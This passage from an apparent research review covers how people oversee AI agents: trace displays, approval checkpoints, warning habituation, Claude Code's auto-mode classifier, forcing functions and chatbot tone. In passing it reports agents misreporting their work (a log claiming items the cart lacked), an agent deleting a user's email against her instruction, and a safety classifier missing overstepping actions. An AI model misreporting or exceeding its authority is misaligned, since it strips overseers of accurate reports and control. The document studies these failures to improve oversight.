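The aquarium mistakes were small steps in a long record. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

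Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something seemed wrong, which saves time but misses errors that look normal. Reading the trace didn't always reveal errors either. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Some participants had doubts but didn't follow them up. One decided "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent wasn't on the official website.

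For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the main steps as connected boxes. A citation view explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification view listed the task's requirements, each with a ticked or empty box, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants then judged finished answers, some right and some wrong.

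| Display | Judged correctly: wrong answers | Judged correctly: right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The ranking is plausible but far from established. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23. Each display had its own set of questions, so the specification view may have had easier ones, and people spent longer with it.

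The participants' comments make it more plausible. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows that the agent took a step but not how well. For the expense check, it might read "Read receipts, convert currencies, compare with limit". Those steps are reasonable, and the assistant followed them when it got claim 141 wrong.

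Of the three displays, the specification view was the most popular on average and the flowchart the least. People praised the stated assumptions, which sometimes helped them find errors. One liked that the view showed what the agent hadn't been able to find. But some felt lost without the order of events and went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays. Users also complained that citations let them check the agent's work only along the path it had taken, not against other sources.

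The third study combined these ideas in a design that kept the full trace and added requirements, assumptions, highlights and links between them. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the original trace, and two answers in each set were wrong. The effect size g again compares each difference with the typical spread, here the spread between answers.

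| Measure | Original trace | New design | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, errors found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence, errors missed (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

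Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new design helped people find errors faster, but that it had no meaningful effect on accuracy and made people more confident when they missed an error. The intervals in the table are wide, and the one for speed includes zero. Only the interval for the increase in misplaced confidence excludes zero, very narrowly.

The reported averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the original trace or the new design, so accuracy rose slightly with the new design only because they rejected two fewer right answers.

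The ticks may partly explain the participants' confidence. The researchers based the display on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Many participants relied heavily on the list of requirements. One accepted an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. Another disliked how the tick made the system seem completely certain.

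In the officer's workflow, a tick beside "All amounts in euros" would come from the same reading of the receipts that produced the mistake. The tick would be more useful if ordinary software compared the currency on each receipt with the currency in the table, or if the interface left the box for her to tick.

The employees in these studies were familiar with agents, and in the third study they could do the tasks themselves in the browser. This may have reduced the difference in results between the two designs. People who want a quick check at work might depend more on the display. The third study used runs from GPT-5. A newer agent would probably make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but that alone wouldn't make the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

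### Warnings that users can act on

Warnings can direct a reviewer to a suspicious step. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters what the reviewer can do after seeing a warning. MUSE is a second agent that monitors a data-science agent. It groups that agent's log into stages, such as cleaning the data or training a model, and shows each stage at any of five levels of detail, from a title to the full code. If a stage looks suspicious, MUSE puts a warning on it. The reviewer can then ask for the reason, choose a suggested repair, or have MUSE write a test.

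Fifteen people each built two prediction models, such as one for food delivery times. Five used MUSE and five worked with raw logs. The other five had layered summaries and warnings from the same detector as MUSE, but had to make any repairs outside the display.

| | Raw logs | Layered summaries | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
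| Warnings shown in total | None | 39 | 36 |
| Average warnings fixed | None shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The warnings came from the same source, so the large difference in how many problems people fixed probably comes from how easy it was to respond. A display can also reduce the work of fixing a problem once a reviewer notices it. People with MUSE also scrolled 61 times per task, compared with 147 for those with raw logs.

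Both groups with warnings succeeded in nine of ten tasks, so the extra repairs didn't lead to more correct results. Many of the warnings may have flagged harmless issues, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many identified real mistakes. The groups were also tiny, and the raw logs had neither summaries nor warnings, so we can't tell which of the two raised the success rate from 50% to 90%.

The warnings people ignored are more relevant to the finance officer. People often acted on warnings about method, where the fix was obvious, such as a warning that the agent had tested its model on only one part of the data. They mostly ignored warnings that required them to know what the data meant, even though unverified assumptions about the data's structure were the most common kind of problem, at 56% of the total. An assistant makes such an assumption when it treats every number in the "amount"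 column as euros. A warning about this would be much more useful to the officer, who knows that the sales team travels to Switzerland, than to a temporary colleague who doesn't.

### Does a fixed format make errors easier to spot?

A pre-configured workflow returns its results in the same layout every time. Its defenders can argue that this makes errors stand out, because the reviewer knows where to look and can compare one case with the next. The officer can sort her table by traveller and see that one person claimed two dinners on the same evening. With 200 separately worded paragraphs, she would have to remember the first dinner when she got to the second.

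The evidence for this is indirect. The specification view, which puts every task into the same two lists, had the best results of the three hand-made displays, although the questions differed. People with layered summaries, who also had warnings, did better than those with raw logs. Most participants in the smaller industrial study preferred the dashboard when they needed high confidence, but that was only a preference. InkSync's preset tools left fewer language problems, but that result reflects how well the tools found problems in a draft, not how well people reviewed the tools' work.

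The counterargument is that a uniform layout makes a wrong entry look like the right ones. A receipt in francs stands out, but not after the assistant has entered it as "€118" in a column of euro amounts. If the crew near Strasbourg did confuse the two modes, the wrong setting appeared as a short number in the usual window. The best experimental support is the third agent study, where people with a tidy list of requirements were more confident in the errors they missed. However, that result rests on 11 missed errors in each condition, and the design differed from the original trace in several other ways.

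None of these experiments gave people the same mistakes in both a fixed and a varied layout, so the claim is untested. Both arguments could be right, but about different errors. Suppose the officer sorts her table by city, and one column shows the currency the assistant read on each receipt. If the assistant misread one of 40 Basel receipts, she will probably notice one "EUR" among 39 entries of "CHF". If it misread all 40 as "EUR", the entries match and look correct.

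## Asking the user to approve plans and actions

Sorting the table by city or opening a receipt helps only if the finance officer decides to do it. A checkpoint makes her respond before the work continues, so nobody pays claim 141 before she has had a chance to review it. But she has to answer with whatever she knows at that moment, and by the fiftieth request she may be checking less carefully.

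### What the user knows at each point

An assistant can ask the user to approve a plan before starting it, a single action before taking it, or a finished result before anyone uses it.

In the expense check, a plan might read "Read the receipts, convert the amounts to euros, apply version 4 of the policy, prepare the payments". The officer can check whether this is the job she wants and add the trade fair exception before the assistant starts. She can't catch the mistake in claim 141 at this stage, because the assistant makes it later, while carrying out the plan.

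A request to approve an action, such as "Pay €118 for claim 141", is more specific than a request to approve a plan. The user knows what will happen if she agrees, but she may not know where the €118 came from. If she reviews a finished result instead, she can compare it with the evidence, but she has to do the full work of verifying it. Her approval then matters only if the assistant waits for it before sending the payments.

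The timing of approval requests matters, as the failed pizza order shows, where one logged item was missing from the cart. A user who approved each addition would have approved only correct requests and missed the problem. They would have had a much better chance of noticing it if the assistant had shown them the actual cart and asked for approval just before payment.

### Editing plans and approving steps

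*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what users gain from editing an agent's plan and from approving each action. The 248 online participants used a GPT-3.5-turbo agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and repaying a credit card. One group could edit the plan before the agent started, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The agent's original plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

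| | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct results, all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Change an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Overall, involving people did not clearly change how many tasks were completed correctly. Editing slightly lowered average plan quality, largely because people changed plans that were already correct. On the alarm task, this led to significantly more wrong results.

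Involvement helped when it exposed the mistake. The currency task required two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but few got the right result. Their failure may reflect how well they remembered this agent's one-action limit from the tutorial as much as how well people review plans.

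The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have seen from the plan. People who approved each action did much better than those who didn't, but more than three-quarters of those who approved each action still ended up with a wrong result.

Approving a good plan therefore doesn't guarantee a correct result. About a third of the 717 cases with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but gave at least one of them a wrong value. The expense assistant made this kind of mistake with the Swiss dinner.

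Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted this trust as calibrated if someone trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted a lower-rated one. By that measure, participants' trust was calibrated about half the time in all four groups. In the two groups that couldn't edit the currency plan, 80% and 89% trusted it, although it never led to a correct result. The researchers suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look plausible.

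The measure is too strict in some cases, though. Anyone who trusted the credit card plan counted as miscalibrated because the plan had only a middling rating, but it led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone.

Involvement also increased participants' mental load. It made them less confident in the stage they had worked on, but no better at judging it. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. One participant found planning "really challenging" and mostly left the plans alone because they looked fine. A current agent would make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo, so users would have fewer bad plans to fix and more good plans that their edits could make worse.

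### Plans and action guards in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser agent that combines both kinds of approval. In co-planning, the agent writes a plan as a list of plain-language steps. The user can edit the list directly, ask for changes in the chat, or have the agent write a new plan. The agent doesn't start until the user accepts the plan. This lets users apply what they know about the task. For example, if the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it can change that step.

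Once the work starts, an action guard determines which actions need approval. The developer labels every type of action in advance. The agent can carry out actions that can always be undone or have no lasting effect, such as scrolling, without approval, but the user must approve those that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file. Clicking a button could be either, so a separate language model checks each case to determine whether approval is needed.

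The team first tested the system on 162 questions that required research and tool use, with a language model playing the user. The agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user who had a human-written solution plan for each question, it answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The improvement is large, but real users rarely have a written solution. The simulated user also supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks, so some of the gain did not come from the agent.

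Twelve people then used Magentic-UI for an hour, apparently in the same sessions that produced the failed pizza order. They often edited the plan, usually to add a preference, and several liked being able to do so. But three were disappointed when the agent didn't adopt their changes. In Magentic-UI, an accepted plan guides a language model, which may do more in a step than the step's description mentions.

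They disagreed about how often the agent should ask for approval. Six thought it needn't ask before adding something to a shopping cart. Two found the number of requests about right, and two others preferred more requests than strictly necessary. They named payments most often as an action worth stopping to ask about. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan when they had asked for the change themselves. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, participants could also give feedback or choose another action.

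None of the 24 staged attacks and risky requests succeeded against the default system. But the system also ran in isolation, with a browser that held none of the user's passwords, so the test doesn't show how much the approvals helped.

### Warnings that keep coming back

The main worry about frequent approval requests is habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Some of the best field data on it comes from web browsers.

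In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 9% to 23% of the warnings about malware and phishing. They clicked through 33% of Firefox's warnings about a site's security certificate and 70.2% of Chrome's. So users do heed many warnings, but their responses to a similar problem differed greatly between the two browsers.

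Part of the explanation may be how often each type of warning is correct. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while a certificate warning can appear simply because a server is set up badly. The browsers' designs also differed. Firefox required three clicks to continue and by default remembered the user's choice for that site, while Chrome required one click and showed the same warning again on the next visit.

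Akhawe and Felt found that users paid less attention where warnings were more frequent. This is consistent with habituation but doesn't prove it, because people who see many warnings may differ in other ways. Technically skilled users, for instance, seemed to ignore warnings more often. Some people who clicked through were still thinking about the decision, since a fifth of those who bypassed Firefox's certificate warning first unticked the option to remember their choice.

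Responses to alerts in clinical software are similarly hard to interpret. Doctors override many of the drug-safety alerts in prescribing systems. If a patient has safely taken two drugs together for years, overriding an alert about the combination is probably right. A high override rate therefore includes both sensible and careless dismissals. Following every alert isn't a good goal either, since participants in the prescribing experiments made errors by following incorrect advice. To find out whether doctors have stopped reading alerts, researchers would have to check how they respond to important ones.

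### What Anthropic reported in 2026

The same problem affects the approval rates that Anthropic has published for its programming agent, Claude Code. The rates come from Anthropic's own data, and the company published most of them to explain or promote a feature that replaces these approvals.

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*), Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file change and command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an acceptance rate of 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which might come from measuring a different period or counting differently.

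Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its requests to approve individual actions. Users may read plans more carefully, or they may just have more opinions about them. They can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% isn't a rate of detected errors.

The 97% approval rate also doesn't show that users click without reading. If one request in 300 is wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 299, or 99.7%. Someone who approves 97% refuses nine in 300, at least eight of them harmless.

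Anthropic's experiment is more informative because it measured how often people caught a dangerous command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the experiment replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. We would expect this drop from habituation, but fatigue or a wish to finish could also produce it.

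Anthropic's testers weren't protecting their own projects. In a laboratory study of browser warnings that Akhawe and Felt describe, more than 40% of participants said the lab setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to complete the task. The testers may have had the same reasons, so 13.6% is probably lower than the rate among people whose own projects are at risk.

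In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, judges actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In Anthropic's earlier and much smaller test on real cases, the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

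The classifier also checks for dangerous actions rather than mistakes in the work. A similar check on the finance officer's assistant might stop it from emailing all 200 claims to a stranger, but a mistaken payment of €118 to an employee would not count as dangerous.

### From approving to interrupting

Many Claude Code users had already stopped approving each step. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

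In a February 2026 analysis, Anthropic examined how people's oversight of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. New users let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also increase with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the analysis, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

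Experienced users may have found a better way to supervise by letting the agent work, watching for trouble, and stepping in when they see it. The Decoder is more sceptical, noting that these users don't intervene much more often. A turn without approvals may also contain many more actions, so interruptions per action could have stayed the same or fallen.

Settings may explain some of the trend. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of everything by default, so users who wanted it to work more independently had to turn the requests off, and new users may not have done so yet.

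Interrupting also takes a different skill. When the agent asks for approval, the user at least knows there is something to decide. To interrupt, they have to notice the problem while the agent keeps working, and in the older experiments on automation, people often missed what the system didn't flag. An interruption can also come too late, as Summer Yue's did when the agent was deleting her email.

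### Sixty requests an hour

Suppose the officer's assistant asks for permission 60 times an hour, and she needs 20 seconds to consider each request. She then spends 20 minutes of every hour on approvals. If one request in 300 is wrong, she gets a wrong one every five hours on average. Over those five hours she spends 100 minutes on approvals, which costs about €67 at €40 an hour.

If she catches every wrong request, the approvals are worth her time when the average mistake would cost more than €67. If she catches only 13.6%, as the testers did, the threshold rises to about €490. Someone who catches so few probably spends less than 20 seconds on each request. At two seconds each, the threshold falls to €49, but most of the mistakes still go through with her approval on record.

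The calculation leaves out the time lost to interruptions, which may exceed the 20 minutes. She is using the assistant so that she can do other things, which is hard when a request arrives every minute.

### Asking less, or asking about something exact

The obvious remedy is to ask only about actions that are costly or hard to reverse. Suppose three of the 60 hourly requests are for payments, and these include all the wrong ones. If the assistant asks only about payments, one request in 15 will be wrong, and she will have far more reason to read each one. Claude Code's auto mode partly follows this approach by letting the agent read files and edit those within the project without asking, since programmers can review and reverse the edits later.

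But somebody has to decide which actions need approval, and the mistake may happen at a different step from the one that causes harm. On claim 141, the assistant went wrong while reading a receipt, which is harmless in itself. Whether other actions are acceptable depends on context. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

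Grouping approval requests reduces interruptions without leaving any requests out. The officer could receive one list of payments at four o'clock, and she may find similar cases easier to judge side by side. Two of the Magentic-UI participants wanted the agent to ask several questions at once. But with an "Approve all" button, she can approve 171 payments as casually as one, and she still needs as long to check each receipt. The assistant also has to wait for her answer or continue with work she may later reject.

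If an action is easy to undo, the assistant may not need to ask first. The officer can look at what happened and reverse it, which is often easier than imagining what a proposed action would do. Four people in the Magentic-UI study asked for a similar feature that would let them change a completed step and rerun the task from there. Undo works well for a spreadsheet but badly for an email that someone has read. The officer also has to notice the mistake while she can still reverse it, and she has no reason to look for a silent error. Holding payments until Friday would give her more time, but it wouldn't make the error in claim 141 any easier to notice.

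A stricter approach ties approval to the exact details shown. EU payment rules do this for online payments that require strong authentication. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the authentication code.

The officer's workflow could ask her to approve "€118.00 to this traveller's account for claim 141". Ordinary software would take those details from the payment order, not from the assistant's description of it, and block any payment that differed. Her approval would then cover only that amount, whereas typing "OK, deal with them" in a chat might cover a different one. This would also protect her if the assistant described one payment but prepared another.

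She would see the exact payment but not that the receipt was in francs, so she would approve it and get exactly what she approved. Precise details can also be hard to judge. Anthropic's testers saw the text of the dangerous command, and most approved it.

### Fixed checkpoints and an agent's own requests

A designer can put a checkpoint at a set point in a workflow, for example between the verdicts and the payments. The officer then knows when it will come and can set aside time for it. She sees the same kind of information each month, and if ordinary software controls the checkpoint, the model can't skip it. Yue's instruction to her email agent wasn't enforced by a checkpoint like this.

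Designers place fixed checkpoints where they expect things to go wrong. The workflow will stop before paying 171 routine claims, but it may not stop for a receipt in a currency nobody thought of. If nothing has gone wrong at a checkpoint for two years, the user may also approve it from habit.

An agent that asks questions while it works can respond to what it finds. It might stop at the first Swiss receipt and ask, "Is this amount in francs?" That question would prevent the mistake in claim 141 and every similar one, and any checkpoint before payment is unlikely to work as well.

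But the agent has to recognise that it needs help, and it won't ask about an assumption it treats as certain, such as that 118 means euros. In the Magentic-UI test with the better-informed simulated user, 48% of tasks still ended in a wrong answer, and the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. At least 38% of tasks therefore went wrong without a request for help. The developers had instructed the agent to do its best before asking. A different instruction might have produced more questions, but not necessarily better ones, because agents often ask about things the user has already said.

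None of these studies compared fixed checkpoints with an agent's own requests on the same mistakes. A workflow can use both, along with rules that trigger a request automatically. For example, Anthropic's auto mode returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The expense workflow could always stop before payment, let the assistant ask about anything unclear, and have ordinary software send the user a request whenever a receipt from outside the euro area has no currency code. Claim 141 would trigger this last rule if the assistant had read the restaurant's address correctly.

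## Prompts and wording that change how much users check

A checkpoint can make the finance officer stop at claim 141, the Swiss dinner, but she can still approve it without thinking. Some designs therefore try to make people reason before they accept an answer. Fluent, friendly replies, however, may make her feel that there is nothing to check.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that pushes people to reason about a decision as they make it. Medicine has used these for some time, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs that make doctors pause before settling on a diagnosis. Training differs because it happens in advance and people have to remember it later.

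Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants. Each question showed a photo of a meal, and participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

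Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In the first forcing design, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the second, they answered alone and could then revise their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
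|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design followed it less often and found the right ingredient more than three times as often, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. For the whole decision, including the replacement, they followed wrong suggestions only slightly less often (26% compared with 30%), a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment found no clear difference between the three forcing designs, so it gives designers no basis for choosing among them.

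Across all the questions, the forcing designs made no detectable difference to performance, probably because people did better when the AI was wrong but worse when it was right. By a rough calculation from the averages in the table, when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 67% of the time with a forcing design and 72% without one. That gap may not be real, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so even a small loss on its good suggestions would cancel most of a larger gain on its bad ones.

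### Who disliked the forcing designs and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike the designs that worked, but were only partly right. Participants found the forcing designs more complex but not more difficult to use. They rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 on a five-point scale with the forcing designs and 3.78 with the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The more people liked and trusted their system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong.

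People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy demanding mental work, showed the clearer dislike of the forcing designs. They rated the forcing designs at 3.44 and the ordinary ones at 3.75, while the other half of the sample, if anything, slightly preferred the forcing designs. Perhaps the people who enjoy demanding mental work felt they didn't need a prompt to think, but with the ordinary designs they followed the AI to the wrong ingredient 77% of the time.

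When the AI was wrong, the share who removed the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% in the half of participants with a high need for cognition (those who like thinking hard) and from 9% to 26% in the other half. On the whole decision, only the first group clearly improved, from 2% to 11%, while the second went from 3% to 6%. Buçinca and colleagues raise the concern that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. Their results give some reason to look into this, but they tested each group separately and didn't report a test of the difference between them.

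The participants could see the meal, so once they started thinking, they had evidence to work from, which the finance officer may lack. Hiding the verdict on claim 141 wouldn't help her if the table still showed only the assistant's amount in euros. The prompt has to come before she sees the assistant's mistake. For example, the workflow could show her the receipt and ask for the amount and currency before it reveals what the assistant read.

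### Rewards and feedback with a language model

The meal experiment used a simulated AI. In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead gave people a real chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Participants solved seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

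In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open the assistant whenever they liked. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77% compared with 65%, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

People opened the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, their final answer matched its answer 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the assistant's influence because it leaves out the puzzles on which people didn't open the chat, and because the wrong answer was always one that many people would have given anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer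 as their own with little scrutiny. But a matching answer doesn't show how much thought went into it.

Their third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback, rather than a forcing function, would make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without rewards or feedback. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

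This is a better result than the forcing designs achieved, because people became more selective instead of just more reluctant to accept the assistant's answers. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, their sensitivity, d′, rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2. These figures are approximate because they pool everyone's answers. Some of the gain came from people trying harder at the puzzles, since they scored 64.2% on one puzzle without the assistant, compared with 42.4% for the others.

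The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. The feedback would be difficult to copy in an office, because someone would have to check each row before telling the officer whether she was right. Her company could audit a few dozen claims each quarter and show her which errors she missed, but she would learn about them weeks later, and this experiment doesn't show whether delayed feedback works. Even with immediate feedback and a reward, people who consulted the assistant followed most of its wrong answers.

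### Safety cues for older users

A much lighter approach is to put a reminder under the answer. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. They showed participants screenshots of a chat assistant answering two questions, one about a service or travel decision and one about sleep and tiredness. For half the participants, the screenshots included a bundle of safety cues. These were a row of labels with names such as "authoritative source A" and a short panel with a warning that the answer might be incomplete and a recommendation to check authoritative sources or ask a professional.

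People who saw the cues reported a stronger intention to verify the answers, averaging 4.72 out of 7 compared with 4.41. Adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, the difference was 0.29 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.46). They understood the answers equally well, didn't find them harder to read, and intended to rely on them about as much.

The panel displayed advice to consult authoritative sources and professionals, and people then reported in the survey whether they intended to, so some may simply have repeated the advice. Yu and colleagues also offered everyone an optional panel of source information. Of the people with the cues, 42% opened it at least once, compared with 27% of the others. After the same adjustment, that difference could be due to chance, and opening a panel takes a single tap, which is much less effort than calling a doctor.

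The survey couldn't measure error detection, because the answers contained no errors. Participants also couldn't type anything. They saw the cues only twice, so the survey doesn't show whether people would stop noticing them after a month. The source labels didn't lead to real sources. A user who expects "authoritative source A" to support the answer might check less, although the survey didn't find greater reliance. The survey is reasonable evidence that a small reminder can change what older users say they will do without making a screen harder to read.

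### Uncertainty in the assistant's own words

Yu's panel was a fixed notice that would appear under any answer, but an assistant can also express doubt within the reply. In a 2024 experiment with medical questions, Kim and colleagues compared answers that began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", with answers that began impersonally, such as "It's not clear, but...". The first-person wording made people less likely to agree with the system and more likely to answer correctly. The impersonal wording had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

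Participants in Kim's experiment could also look things up elsewhere. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that those who had AI answers checked facts less often and did worse than those without AI. Searching the web reduced their agreement with the system and improved their accuracy, but not enough to match people without AI. Wording that expressed doubt therefore helped, but it didn't remove the risk that came with having a ready answer.

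This result is hard to reconcile with the medical experiment on highlighted uncertainty, in which no display made people significantly more accurate. Wording may work better than shading or scores because readers can't easily skip the start of a sentence. But the two experiments used different questions and different signals, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Stated doubt helps a reviewer find errors only if the assistant expresses it more often when it is wrong. If every reply begins with "I'm not sure", she will query more of everything, whether it is right or wrong. As with shaded words, the assistant would probably express no doubt about a silent error like the one in claim 141.

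### Warm replies and the decision to check

Kim's experiment relied on people's own reports of whether they had looked anything up. Yazan and colleagues instead used a browser extension to log the pages their 199 participants visited. Each participant answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which gave wrong answers to half of them. One version of the chatbot was neutral, while the other opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could also search the web using a button below the chat.

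Warmth had no detectable effect on how often people checked or how many questions they got right. When the chatbot was wrong, however, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Their estimated odds of agreeing were about twice as high with the warm version, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost none to nearly four times the odds.

Warmth increased the odds of agreement by similar amounts for wrong answers (about 2.1 times, p = 0.03) and right ones (about 1.9 times, p = 0.057), so the simpler reading is that it made people a little more agreeable in general. Yazan and colleagues treat the result as a specific danger of warmth because only the increase for wrong answers was statistically significant, but the two estimates are too close to support that distinction. For both kinds of answer together, the effect could be chance (p = 0.08). Participants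 also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one), so the experiment tested the effect of extra warmth rather than of any warmth at all.

Eighty-two people visited at least one non-AI website for every one of the six questions, while 63 visited none during the whole experiment. People who generally trusted chatbots checked other sources less. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked it, as we would expect if the errors had no visible signs.

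People usually check less than many of these results suggest. In the negotiation experiment, only 2.4% of messages asked the assistant to verify or support something. The search button may have encouraged checking, and most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual.

More visits to ordinary websites weren't associated with better answers, partly because the researchers had picked wrong answers that were common in search results. One was that Asian elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror (the right answer was bottlenose dolphins). Somebody who opened one page to confirm the chatbot's answer could easily find the same mistake there. In the officer's rule for when to check, these checks had a low q, the chance that a check reveals the mistake. People who consulted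 other AI tools did better overall, but the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more of them.

### Does a chat reply hide errors better than a table?

Chat might make people worse at catching errors, but these experiments don't establish that it does. A chat reply contains an explanation in fluent sentences, may sound friendly, and usually sounds confident. A table of verdicts has almost none of these qualities. If they lead people to accept more of what they read, the officer should miss more errors in a conversation than in the output of her form.

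Almost none of the evidence tests that conclusion. Yazan and colleagues compared a warm chatbot with a less warm one, and Kim compared different wordings of the same answers. Shaw and Nave compared a chat assistant with no assistant. A difference between two styles of chat shows that style matters, but it doesn't show that a form would do better. A company concerned about warmth can keep the chat and tell its assistant to stop using emojis.

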